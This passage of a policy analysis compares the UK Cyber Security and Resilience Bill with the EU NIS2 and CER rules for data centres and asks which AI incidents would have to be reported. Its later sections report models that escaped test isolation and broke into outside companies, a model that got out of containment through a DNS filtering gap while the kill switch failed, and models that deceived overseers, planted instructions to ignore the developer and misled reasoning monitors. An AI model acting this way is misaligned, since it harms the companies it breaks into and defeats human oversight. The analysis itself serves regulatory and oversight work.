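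The Bill's text was still changing in August, when *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government was considering further measures for essential services, including a ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, which became the clause on loss of control of AI agents.

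MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. They rejected one, Lords Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to the vote-tracking site Ayes and Noes. Nearly all the MPs who voted to reject it were Labour, and the Conservatives voted to keep it. The Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. Peers can then accept the Commons' decisions or send the Bill back, and it can go for Royal Assent once the two Houses agree.

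The government plans to bring the data-centre measures into force through secondary legislation, so even after Royal Assent, operators would have no duties under the Bill until a date that ministers set in regulations. Ministers have also promised regulations on what makes an incident significant. It would be sensible to have these ready by the same date, because otherwise operators would have to apply the near-miss test without guidance on its limits. The code of practice and the more detailed security requirements could come later, because the basic duties can operate without them.

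If ministers brought the security and reporting duties into force on 1 October 2027, for example, with no transitional arrangements, the operator of a 20-megawatt site would have to comply from that day but would have until the end of December to register. For up to three months, Ofcom could therefore be responsible for regulating companies it didn't know about.

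## What do the EU's NIS2 and CER directives require of data centres?

The EU adopted its rules for data centres on 14 December 2022, almost three years before ministers introduced the Bill in Britain. Nearly all the duties are in NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). Governments can identify a data-centre operator as critical under the CER Directive, but the operator is exempt from most of the duties that a power company or railway would have. Both directives bind member states, which must pass their own laws before companies have any duties. Some had still not done so in the second half of 2026.

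### Which providers NIS2 covers

NIS2 has separate entries for data-centre providers and cloud providers, because many data centres are not part of a cloud service. Both come under digital infrastructure, one of the directive's sectors "of high criticality". NIS2's definition of a data-centre service is close to the Bill's. Cloud services include ready-to-use software as well as servers and storage, so a company that sells an online accounting program may also be a cloud provider.

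The definition does not cover data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. This exclusion appears in a recital, an explanatory note at the start of an EU law that helps courts interpret the rules but does not create any. It is probably safe to rely on, because the definition covers only services, and a company that runs a data centre for itself is not providing a service to anybody.

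An AI developer could therefore build a 200-megawatt site, use it only to train its own models, and have no data-centre duties under NIS2. The Bill would cover the same site in Britain, where the threshold for in-house data centres is 10 megawatts. NIS2 does cover a hospital group's own server hall, because it lists healthcare providers and requires them to protect all the systems they use. A company that only trains models is not clearly on the list, though it might count as a "research organisation", a category for bodies whose main goal is applied research for commercial use. However, the drafters of NIS2 discussed AI as a tool for detecting cyber attacks and left the regulation of models to what became the EU AI Act.

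Unlike the Bill, which sets its threshold for data centres in megawatts, NIS2 generally applies to firms with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Staff and turnover elsewhere in a corporate group usually count, although a member state can disregard them if the firm's systems and services are independent of the group. An independent operator with 40 staff, a turnover of €8 million and a single 5-megawatt site would normally be exempt from NIS2, even though its site would be five times the Bill's minimum size.

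NIS2 applies to a firm of any size in a listed sector if, for example, it is a country's only provider of an essential service or its failure could significantly affect public safety or health.

NIS2 classes the companies it covers as either "essential" or "important". A data-centre or cloud provider is essential if it has at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Smaller providers are normally important. Both groups have the same security and reporting duties, but a regulator can carry out random checks and regular audits at an essential provider without suspecting that it has broken the rules. For an important provider, the regulator acts after receiving evidence or an indication that the company has broken them.

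### Security duties and the people responsible for them

Article 21 sets the same "appropriate and proportionate" standard as British law, but adds a minimum list of measures:

- policies on risk analysis and the security of information systems
- procedures for handling incidents
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- security in dealings with direct suppliers
- security when buying, developing and maintaining systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
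- ways to assess whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and staff training
- policies on encryption
- staff security, access control and a record of assets
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate.

The measures must protect the physical surroundings of computer systems as well as the systems themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for digital providers and applies directly across the EU without being rewritten into national law. Its recitals suggest that providers consider a separate fire compartment for the data centre, flood detectors, temperature and humidity sensors, emergency power, and continuous, redundant air conditioning. Where the text allows, a company can decide that some of the detailed requirements are inappropriate or not feasible for it, but it must document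 its reasons. An inspector can then challenge a decision the company made before anything went wrong. Under the Bill as introduced, British operators would have to wait for a code of practice or further regulations for comparable detail.

The duty to manage suppliers also affects firms that the directive doesn't cover. A cloud provider that rents space in a colocation site has to consider the operator's security practices and put suitable security clauses in the contract. The small operator with a 5-megawatt site might have no duties under NIS2, but its largest customer could still insist on many of the same measures.

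Article 20 makes security a responsibility of the company's management body, usually its board. Board members must approve the security measures, oversee their implementation and undergo training, and they can be held liable if the company breaches Article 21. The directive does not require member states to let outsiders sue directors for damage, so a director's risk in practice depends on national law. If other enforcement has failed and an essential provider has missed a final deadline, authorities must be able to seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions. The ban ends once the company fixes the problem.

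Member states must set the maximum fine for essential providers no lower than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important providers, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. In both cases, the percentage gives the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million. The Bill's maximum of 4% is twice the EU figure for essential providers.

### What companies must report, and when

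Article 23 requires a company to report any "significant incident" in three main stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company must send an early warning that indicates, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send an incident notification with an initial assessment of the severity and impact and any technical traces of an intruder. A final report is due one month after that notification, and must describe the incident in detail, give the likely root cause and set out the company's response. If the incident is still going on, the company submits a progress report instead, and the final report a month after dealing with the incident.

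Companies send incident reports to the national computer security incident response team or to the regulator, which should reply within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if asked. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. The company must also, "where appropriate", tell customers without undue delay if the incident is likely to disrupt their service.

Requiring a final report is an advantage over the Bill as introduced, because other operators need to know what caused a failure to avoid the same one.

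NIS2 defines a significant incident in general terms, as one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The implementing regulation turns this into tests that a shift manager could apply. Any digital provider it covers must report an incident that has caused, or is capable of causing, one of the following:

- a direct financial loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower
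- the theft of the provider's trade secrets
- a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health.

A provider must also report a break-in that it suspects was malicious when the intruder could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder has not yet done anything. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause and together exceed the financial threshold. Planned maintenance does not count as a significant incident.

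The 5% test matters only to companies with turnover below €10 million, because above that level €500,000 is the lower figure. The loss includes overtime, replacement equipment, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not regulatory fines. For a large data centre with strict service contracts, €500,000 is a small loss.

Data-centre and cloud providers also have thresholds of their own, and meeting any one of them is enough.

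| Event | Data-centre service | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Complete unavailability | Any duration | More than 30 minutes |
| Limited availability | More than one hour | More than one hour, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Data compromised, malice suspected | Always | Always |
| Data compromised, no malice suspected | No specific threshold | Over 5% of EU users or over 1 million affected, whichever is smaller |
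| Physical access to the site compromised | Always | No specific threshold |

The data-centre tests are stricter on outages than the cloud tests. A data-centre operator has to report if a whole site loses power for one minute, but a cloud service can fail completely for half an hour before its provider reaches the specific threshold. One reason may be that a cloud provider can move work to another building, whereas a colocation customer whose servers lose power may have nowhere else to run its work. The data-centre tests also don't depend on how many customers are affected, so, read literally, they could require an operator to report a two-hour failure that limits the service for one small customer.

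### The power failure again, in Frankfurt

Suppose the 20-megawatt site from the earlier example were in Frankfurt. Its grid connection failed at 2 pm on a Tuesday, about 8 megawatts of customers' equipment had shut down by 2.11 pm, and engineers restored full power at 3.30 pm.

The other 12 megawatts kept running, so the service was never completely unavailable, but it was limited for at least 79 minutes and passed the one-hour threshold at 3.11 pm. The reporting clock starts when the operator has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred, which here is probably 3.11 pm. It could have started earlier if, for example, the shift manager had worked out at 2.30 pm that compensation to customers would exceed €500,000, which would have made the incident significant under the financial test.

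If the deadlines run from 3.11 pm, the early warning is due by 3.11 pm on Wednesday and the notification by the same time on Friday. If the operator filed the notification that Friday and the date were 5 February, its final report would be due by 5 March. By then the operator should be able to explain why software stopped two of the generators from connecting.

Small changes to the facts could have removed the duty to report. If the engineers had restored power at 2.45 pm, the partial outage would have lasted about 35 minutes, and the operator would have had to report it only if it met one of the general tests. If they had connected the last two generators before the batteries ran out, customers would have lost nothing. Under NIS2, this would be a near miss, which the operator could choose to report. The Bill would probably make reporting compulsory.

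The cloud provider in the building must apply the reporting thresholds for cloud providers. If it moved its customers' work to another site within 20 minutes, it may have nothing to report. If 8% of its EU users had degraded service until 5 pm, it must report the incident separately from the data-centre operator.

The health test is harder to apply. One customer stores X-rays for hospitals, and the delay could have harmed a patient. The recitals to the implementing regulation give the unavailability of healthcare as an example of a reportable harm, but they also say that providers should not have to collect information they don't have access to. The data-centre operator may know only that a customer in the medical business lost power, and it isn't expected to contact the hospitals to find out more.

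### The supervisor may be in another country

The Frankfurt operator might have to send its reports to the Netherlands. Most companies under NIS2 answer to the country where they are established, but Article 26 puts data-centre, cloud and several other digital providers under the member state of their "main establishment", wherever their buildings are.

A company's main establishment is in the EU country where it predominantly takes its decisions about managing cyber risk. If it takes those decisions outside the EU, or if the country cannot be determined, its main establishment is in the EU country where it carries out its cyber-security operations. If that cannot be determined either, it is in the EU country where the company has the most employees. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services, and falls under that state's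 jurisdiction. If it fails to appoint one, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

Recital 114, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, justifies the rule by the cross-border nature of these services. This is a good argument for cloud providers, which might otherwise have to report the same software fault to 27 regulators, but a weaker one for data centres. Fires, floods and generator failures happen in a particular place, and local authorities have the strongest interest in preventing them. Under the rule, a Dutch regulator could decide whether a nationally important data centre in Germany has adequate backup power.

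Article 37 provides a partial remedy. The Dutch regulator could ask its German counterpart to inspect the site. The Germans could refuse only on limited grounds, such as a lack of legal authority or a threat to national security. The directive also allows joint inspections. Germany could likewise ask the Netherlands to act. But this co-operation takes time and depends on the lead country treating a building in another country as a priority.

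Governments may not have a complete list of those buildings either. Article 27 requires digital providers to register their name, contact details, legal establishments, internet addresses and the countries they serve, and ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, maintains a central register. It does not require them to give the location or capacity of each data centre. The Bill's registration requirement has the same weakness.

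### The CER Directive and its exemption

*Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, known as the CER Directive, covers risks such as natural disasters, sabotage, terrorism and pandemics. NIS2 applies automatically to most companies above a certain size, but a company becomes a "critical entity" under the CER Directive only when a government identifies it as one. Member states had to adopt a strategy and assess the risks to essential services by 17 January 2026, and identify their critical entities by 17 July 2026.

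A company qualifies only if it provides an essential service, if it operates and has its critical infrastructure in the member state, and if an incident could significantly disrupt that service or others that depend on it. To judge how significant the disruption would be, governments consider the number of users, how far other sectors rely on the service, the company's market share, the area affected, whether there are alternatives, and the possible harm to the economy, safety and health. A data centre that hosts a country's payment systems and has no nearby equivalent would be a strong candidate, unlike one of ten similar colocation sites on the edge of a city.

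The government must notify a critical entity within a month of identifying it. An electricity company would then have nine months to assess its own risks. Ten months after the notice, it would also have to take measures to withstand and recover from incidents, keep a resilience plan, appoint a liaison officer and report serious disruption within 24 hours. If it received the notice on 17 August 2026, these duties would start on 17 June 2027.

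The CER Directive's resilience duties do not apply to data centres. Article 8 requires member states to exempt digital infrastructure from the chapter containing those duties, and from the chapters on supervision and on companies that serve six or more member states. Banking and financial market infrastructure have the same exemption. The drafters wanted to avoid regulating the same risks twice, and considered the NIS2 duties "at least equivalent" because they already cover physical threats such as fire, theft and power failure.

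That is largely true of security measures, but less so of reporting. Critical entities in other sectors must report events with "the potential to significantly disrupt" an essential service. Under NIS2, an incident must actually compromise data or a service, even if its worst effects are only possible. An electricity company whose backup control room was useless during an emergency might therefore have to report a disruption that it narrowly avoided, while a data centre that narrowly avoided a similar disruption would not.

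The rules that still apply to data centres resemble the UK's CNI designation. Governments must identify critical providers and include the sector in their strategies and risk assessments. They must support those providers, which can mean guidance, exercises, training or money. They may also impose stricter national rules.

Identification does have one legal effect that the British label lacks. A provider that a government identifies under the CER Directive automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. If Germany decided that the 5-megawatt site with 40 staff was critical, the operator would go from having no NIS2 duties to having all of them, and would face the stricter form of supervision. The two directives can also make different countries responsible for the same operator. Germany identifies critical entities whose infrastructure is in Germany, but if the operator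 takes its security decisions in Amsterdam, the Netherlands supervises it under NIS2.

Critical entities in other sectors must also consider how much they depend on outside providers. An electricity company that runs its billing and control systems from a colocation site should include the loss of that site in its risk assessment, even though the site's operator has no such duty under the CER Directive.

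### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27. In July 2026 it took four of them (Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands) to the EU's Court of Justice, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission asked the court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus daily penalties until it fully complied.

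Ireland still had no NIS2 law in late August (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). France's National Assembly approved a bill on 17 November, but the Assembly and the Senate still had to agree on a common text (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026).

Because of the main-establishment rule, these delays also affect sites in other countries. Italy was one of the first member states to implement NIS2. But if an operator takes its security decisions in Dublin and runs a data centre in Milan, it comes under Irish jurisdiction, and without an Irish law it has no NIS2 duties that either country could enforce. The implementing regulation applies directly but does not solve this, because it only specifies details of duties that national law has to create. The problem is serious in Ireland's case because several large American technology companies have their European headquarters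 there.

Progress on the CER Directive has been no better. Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* reported that on 29 April 2026, eleven weeks before the deadline for identifying critical entities, the Commission took Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to court for failing to transpose the directive. The delay has little immediate effect on data centres, because being identified as critical entities brings them so few duties.

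On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would make the law clearer and compliance easier, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre. The Commission presented them as "simplification measures", alongside a new regulation on ENISA. The proposal is a directive, so every member state will have to transpose it once the European Parliament and the member states' ministers agree on it. Ireland and France could have to amend laws that they have only just passed.

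A cloud provider that suffers a breach may currently have to notify its NIS2 authority and a data protection regulator separately, on different forms. The Digital Omnibus, an earlier package of proposed changes to EU digital laws that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, would create a single entry point for these reports, run by ENISA. The company would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to each authority entitled to receive it. Osborne Clarke (2025) marked the proposed changes on a copy of NIS2 and did the same for the CER Directive in *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025).

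The proposal allows about 18 months after the law takes effect to set up the system, so companies are still reporting to each authority separately at the end of 2026. A single entry point would reduce paperwork for a company with several reporting duties. It would not merge reports from different companies, so the Frankfurt operator and its cloud customer would each still have to file one. It also would not make an event reportable under NIS2 if the event falls outside the directive's definition of an incident.

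### The EU rules and the Bill compared

The UK column follows the Bill as introduced in November 2025.

| | EU: NIS2 and its implementing regulation | UK: the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2023, but not every country has transposed it | Still before Parliament |
| Who is covered | Usually providers with 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Sites of at least 1 megawatt |
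| In-house sites | Excluded | Covered from 10 megawatts |
| Supervisor | Country of the provider's main establishment | Ofcom and the Secretary of State, for sites in the UK |
| Board's role | Must approve and oversee security; members can be liable | No equivalent duty |
| Reports | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month later | 24 hours and 72 hours |
| Significant incident | Numerical thresholds | Factors left to later regulations |
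| Near misses | Voluntary | Compulsory for data centres |
| Warning customers | Without undue delay, where appropriate | As soon as reasonably practicable after the full notification |
| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover (essential); €7 million or 1.4% (important) | £17 million or 4% of turnover |

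## Which AI incidents would already have to be reported?

The Bill and NIS2 would make companies report some AI incidents even without special provisions for AI. For each of five cases, the table shows whether there is an incident in the legal sense, whose systems it affects, whether it is significant, and who must report it to whom. The UK answers use the Bill as introduced in November 2025, without the later clause on AI agents. In these cases, every organisation is large enough to be covered if its sector is, and the AI developer keeps its own servers in a colocation operator's building.

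| Case | Incident, and on whose systems? | Significant? | Who reports under the Bill | Who reports under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A cooling failure takes an AI site offline for three hours | Yes, the operator's and the tenant's | Almost certainly | Data-centre operator, to Ofcom | Data-centre operator, to the authority of its main establishment |
| B. An intruder copies a model's weights from a tenant's servers | Yes, the tenant's | Yes in the EU, unclear in the UK | Probably nobody, unless the servers also run a cloud service | The developer if it is also a cloud provider, otherwise nobody |
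| C. A model under test, wrongly connected to the internet, breaks into outside companies | Yes, the victims' | Depends on what the model reached | Victims in regulated sectors, to their own regulators | Victims in regulated sectors, to their national authorities |
| D. A test shows that a model deceives its overseers, and no system is compromised | Probably not | Does not arise | Nobody | Nobody, though the developer may report voluntarily |
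| E. A customer uses a hosted model to attack a hospital | Yes, the hospital's | Yes, if care suffers | The hospital, to the health regulator | The hospital, to its national authority |

Several answers depend on whether a developer that sells access to its model over the internet is a cloud provider. Neither law mentions AI models. There is a good argument that the developer is one, because its customers share a pool of computing power that expands with demand, and NIS2 counts ready-to-use software as a cloud service. The argument against is that a chatbot user gets answers and has no computing resources to manage. The answers here assume that regulators would treat the developer as a cloud provider, which gives the laws their widest reach. This assumption has a limited effect on the results, because a cloud provider only has to report what happens to its cloud service.

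### A cooling failure

Suppose the site houses a single AI developer that is training a model. The chillers stop for three hours, and the servers shut themselves down before they overheat. Cooling is part of the service the operator sells, so that service has failed completely. In the EU, the operator must report the failure, because any complete loss of a data-centre service counts, however short. In Britain, it would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours.

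The UK answer is slightly uncertain because ministers have yet to define a significant data-centre incident. If they based the definition on the number of users and the area affected, as the Bill does for other essential services, an outage at a training site could rank low on both. The site has one customer, which can restart from its last saved copy of the model, and the public would notice nothing. But losing a whole site for three hours is a significant interruption on any ordinary meaning of the words, so the operator should expect to report it.

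A developer that owned the building would not have to report as the data-centre operator in the EU, but it would in Britain if the site was above 10 megawatts. If the servers were answering customers' requests instead of training a model, the developer might also have to report as a cloud provider.

None of these reports would need to mention AI, and the operator would write much the same report if the data halls had held a bank's payment records instead.

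### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or its filters against misuse. Stealing the weights is an incident under both laws because it breaches the confidentiality of data on a computer system. But the system belongs to the data centre's tenant, which may not be regulated.

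An EU data-centre operator must always report a malicious compromise of data related to the provision of its own service. That would include door-access records, but probably not files on a server that the operator only powers and cools. If such files are stolen, the operator's duty to report depends on how the thief got them. The operator would have to report a breach of physical access if the thief walked into the hall and pulled out a drive, but would probably have nothing to report if the thief copied the files over the internet.

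NIS2 fairly clearly requires an AI developer that is also a cloud provider to report the theft of its trade secrets, such as the weights of a model it has kept private.

It is less certain that the theft would have to be reported in the UK. A cloud provider would have to report it if the intruder affected the security of the systems behind its cloud service and the impact was significant. The first condition is easy to meet if the stolen weights were on servers that also handle customers' requests. The second is harder to meet because, although the loss of data counts in favour of reporting, customers have suffered no disruption and the danger lies in what the thief may do with the model later.

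The Bill's wider test for data centres might also apply. It includes incidents with "any other significant impact in the UK", without requiring that the affected systems be the operator's. Read literally, it could require a colocation operator that learned of the theft to report it. But the same reading could require an operator to report an attack on a hospital merely because the attacker's software was running in its data centre, which Parliament is unlikely to have intended.

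A more sensible reading would cover only incidents that affect the operator's own systems. This would exclude the theft of a tenant's model weights, but would include the theft of a developer's weights if the developer owned the data centre, because the servers would then be the operator's own. A developer that owned a 50-megawatt UK site might therefore have to tell Ofcom about a theft that it would not have to report if it rented the same data halls.

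### Models that broke into outside companies

The third case has already happened several times. Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack, usually by giving it a fictional company to attack inside a closed network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was testing tried to cheat by finding the test's answers. They got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

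Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations from test environments run by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, the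 model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into the company's systems.

The first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for an independent investigation and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

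Other developers had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed such a hack by one of its models on 5 August. Irregular had again given the model internet access by mistake, according to Fortune (2026). The day before Meta's announcement, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed another break-in during one of Irregular's tests and an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately connected models to the internet, but they went beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. It counted 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its Claude Mythos 5 was also involved.

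*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during testing. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), the break-ins took place in May, and Google learned of them at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Public disclosure by the developer |
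|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model, fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI model, AI Security Institute test | From 25 July | 3 August | 4 August |
| Google model, three companies | May | End of July | About 19 September |

Most of the longer delays came before the developer knew anything had happened. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have saved a few days. Anthropic thought that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner. Google is an exception, since it knew about the break-ins about seven weeks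 before the public did.

It can also be hard to establish when a company became aware of an incident. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents gain forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A regulator would have to decide whether the company became aware when the first employee saw the activity or when someone senior understood it. The intrusion into Hugging Face had not yet happened in May, so a report then could only have been a warning.

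### Would the developers have had to report?

The Bill and NIS2 probably would not require a developer to report that its model left a test and entered another company's network, because such an incident does not necessarily affect the developer's cloud service. Both regimes cover Google as a large cloud provider, but if its cloud customers were unaffected, Google was right that these laws did not require it to disclose anything. Anthropic could make the same argument, because it ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to customer data or its sensitive internal systems.

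OpenAI's case is less straightforward because its models also affected its own systems. They caused an outage in an internal software service and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. Both were incidents in the legal sense. But OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, so it would not have had to report them as a cloud provider. If it had run the research in its own large data centre in Britain, the wider test for data-centre operators could have applied.

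Irregular might also have to report, since it worked with at least three of the developers and could have seen that they shared a problem. NIS2 covers companies that manage other organisations' security, and their work can include authorised attempts to break into a customer's network. In these tests, Irregular was measuring what AI models could do rather than protecting a customer's systems, so it probably falls outside that category. The AI Security Institute would not have to report under the Bill either, because government research is not one of the listed sectors.

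The reaction in the United States suggests that developers there would not have had a general duty to report either. In an August 2026 letter responding to the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones). The office warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure.

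### Would the victims have had to report?

A victim can have a duty to report even if the developer whose model attacked it does not. Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and applications for other people, so it may well count as a cloud provider. If it does, and NIS2 applied to it in July, it would have had to report the incident, because an attacker had reached internal datasets and credentials and the company had every reason to suspect malice. Under the Bill, it would have to report to the Information Commission if the impact was significant. Whether it was significant is arguable, because Hugging Face found limited unauthorised access and no tampering with its public models.

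Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its notice does not mention a cyber-security regulator, but the company may still have contacted one.

The answer under NIS2 could be different for a cloud provider that first learned of a break-in from the developer, because some of the EU thresholds apply only if the victim suspects a malicious act. Hugging Face saw an unexplained attack, whereas the victims in Anthropic's case learned from the company that its test had gone wrong. Those victims could argue that nobody had meant any harm. A regulator could reply that the model deliberately broke into a system without permission, and that the victim's data was just as exposed. The regulator has the better argument, since the purpose of the report is to limit the damage. The wording leaves room for dispute, but a careful company would report the break-in.

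Whether the other victims would have to report depends even more on their sector. The security company whose scanner ran the malicious package could be regulated under the Bill if it also manages customers' security. A furniture manufacturer that had the same credentials stolen would have no duty to report under the Bill, which does not cover manufacturing. Data protection law might still require either company to report if the intruder had reached personal data.

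Victims also have to know about an incident before they can report it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins themselves. Any reporting deadlines they had would have started only when Anthropic told them, on 27 July or later, and neither the Bill nor NIS2 clearly required Anthropic to tell them. The duty to report therefore falls on a company that may not know about the incident, even though the developer has a complete record of what the model did.

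### An escape with no known victim

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

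If the model did not compromise anybody else's systems, there was no victim to report the incident. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on where the model was running. If it was running in rented space, neither the colocation operator nor OpenAI would have had to report, because the operator's power, cooling and doors would have worked normally and OpenAI's training environment is not part of a cloud service.

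The Bill might require a report if this happened in a large UK data centre that OpenAI owned. The model got past a security control on the operator's own systems, and data-centre operators must report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. OpenAI could argue that the access was too limited to do serious harm. The failure of the kill switch would weaken that argument, because the company could not be sure of stopping the model if it went further. NIS2 would not require a report in the same situation.

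### A model that deceives its testers

Some of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September involved deception. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models tried to conceal mistakes during training and invented missing historical data. An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites or searched for exposed credentials. These cases are closer to the break-ins.

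If a test reveals only that a model behaves deceptively, there is probably no legal incident, because nobody has lost data or a service. The result is evidence of how the model may behave in future. At most, it is what NIS2 calls a "cyber threat", which organisations may report voluntarily even if the directive does not otherwise cover them.

The Bill defines an incident more broadly, to include events capable of adversely affecting the "operation" of a system. If a developer used software to monitor its models, a model that misled the software would stop it from working properly. This could realistically happen. Anthropic tested new monitors on the record of the malicious package and found that those reading the model's reasoning would have missed the incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led these monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

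Even if a court accepted that a misled monitor was an incident, a developer in rented space would have to report it only if it seriously affected the developer's cloud service. The near-miss rule would not apply, because the colocation operator's systems would be working normally.

OpenAI made its disclosure voluntarily, and one of the six incidents dated from the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. These targets are useful, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change the targets at any time.

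### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a hosted model and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The attack locks staff out of patient records and the hospital cancels operations. In Britain, an NHS trust covered by the Regulations would report to the health regulator, which in England is the Department of Health and Social Care. In the EU, the hospital would report to its national authority or incident response team. The cancelled operations should meet NIS2's general test of severe disruption or considerable damage, which applies because the numerical thresholds for digital providers do not cover hospitals.

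The report might not mention AI. Neither law specifically requires information on whether an attacker used an AI model, and the hospital may not know. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion but could not identify the model when it published its account.

The developer is in a better position to know, but its own service has worked normally. The customer may have tricked the model into ignoring its safety rules, known as jailbreaking. A jailbreak changes what the model will produce but need not compromise the service or anyone's data on it, so it is hard to fit within NIS2's definition of an incident. One could still argue that it is a security failure, since the developer built those rules to prevent misuse. Under the Bill, the developer could also argue that the harm to the hospital was not an impact on its cloud service.

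If the attacker had stolen another customer's account, the developer might have to report that compromise, but the report would concern the account rather than the attack on the hospital.

Developers sometimes share information about such attacks voluntarily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. If a developer stopped an attack before it affected the hospital, neither law would require the developer to warn the hospital. The hospital would have no duty to report the near miss even if it learned of the attack.

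### Harm to a regulated system

Under the Bill and NIS2, the duty to report depends on harm to a regulated system, not on how a model behaved. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July involved three models that behaved differently. One recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Another considered that publishing its malicious package might be a real attack, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. The third stopped when it realised that its target was real. These differences matter to people responsible for AI safety, but they have little bearing on whether anyone must report under either law.

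Whether an incident must be reported depends more on who owned the 15 systems that ran the package. If one had belonged to a regulated water company and the package had disrupted the supply, the company would have had to tell its regulator. The Bill would not have required anyone to report the same behaviour by the model if all 15 systems had belonged to furniture manufacturers.

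## What can a data-centre operator know about the AI it hosts?

A company can report an incident only if it notices the incident or somebody tells it. The best evidence that an AI agent has exceeded its instructions is usually the agent's records of the prompts it received, the text it produced and the actions it took. A company that only runs the building has no access to those records, though a developer that runs its own site may have all of them.

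### What each kind of operator sees

| | Colocation operator | Cloud provider renting out machines | Developer running its own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | By building, hall or rack | By machine, often by chip | By machine and chip |
| Network traffic | Little, unless it also sells connectivity | Volumes and destinations, including traffic between machines | Volumes, destinations and often content |
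| Physical access | Everyone who enters the site | Its own staff and contractors | Everyone who enters the site |
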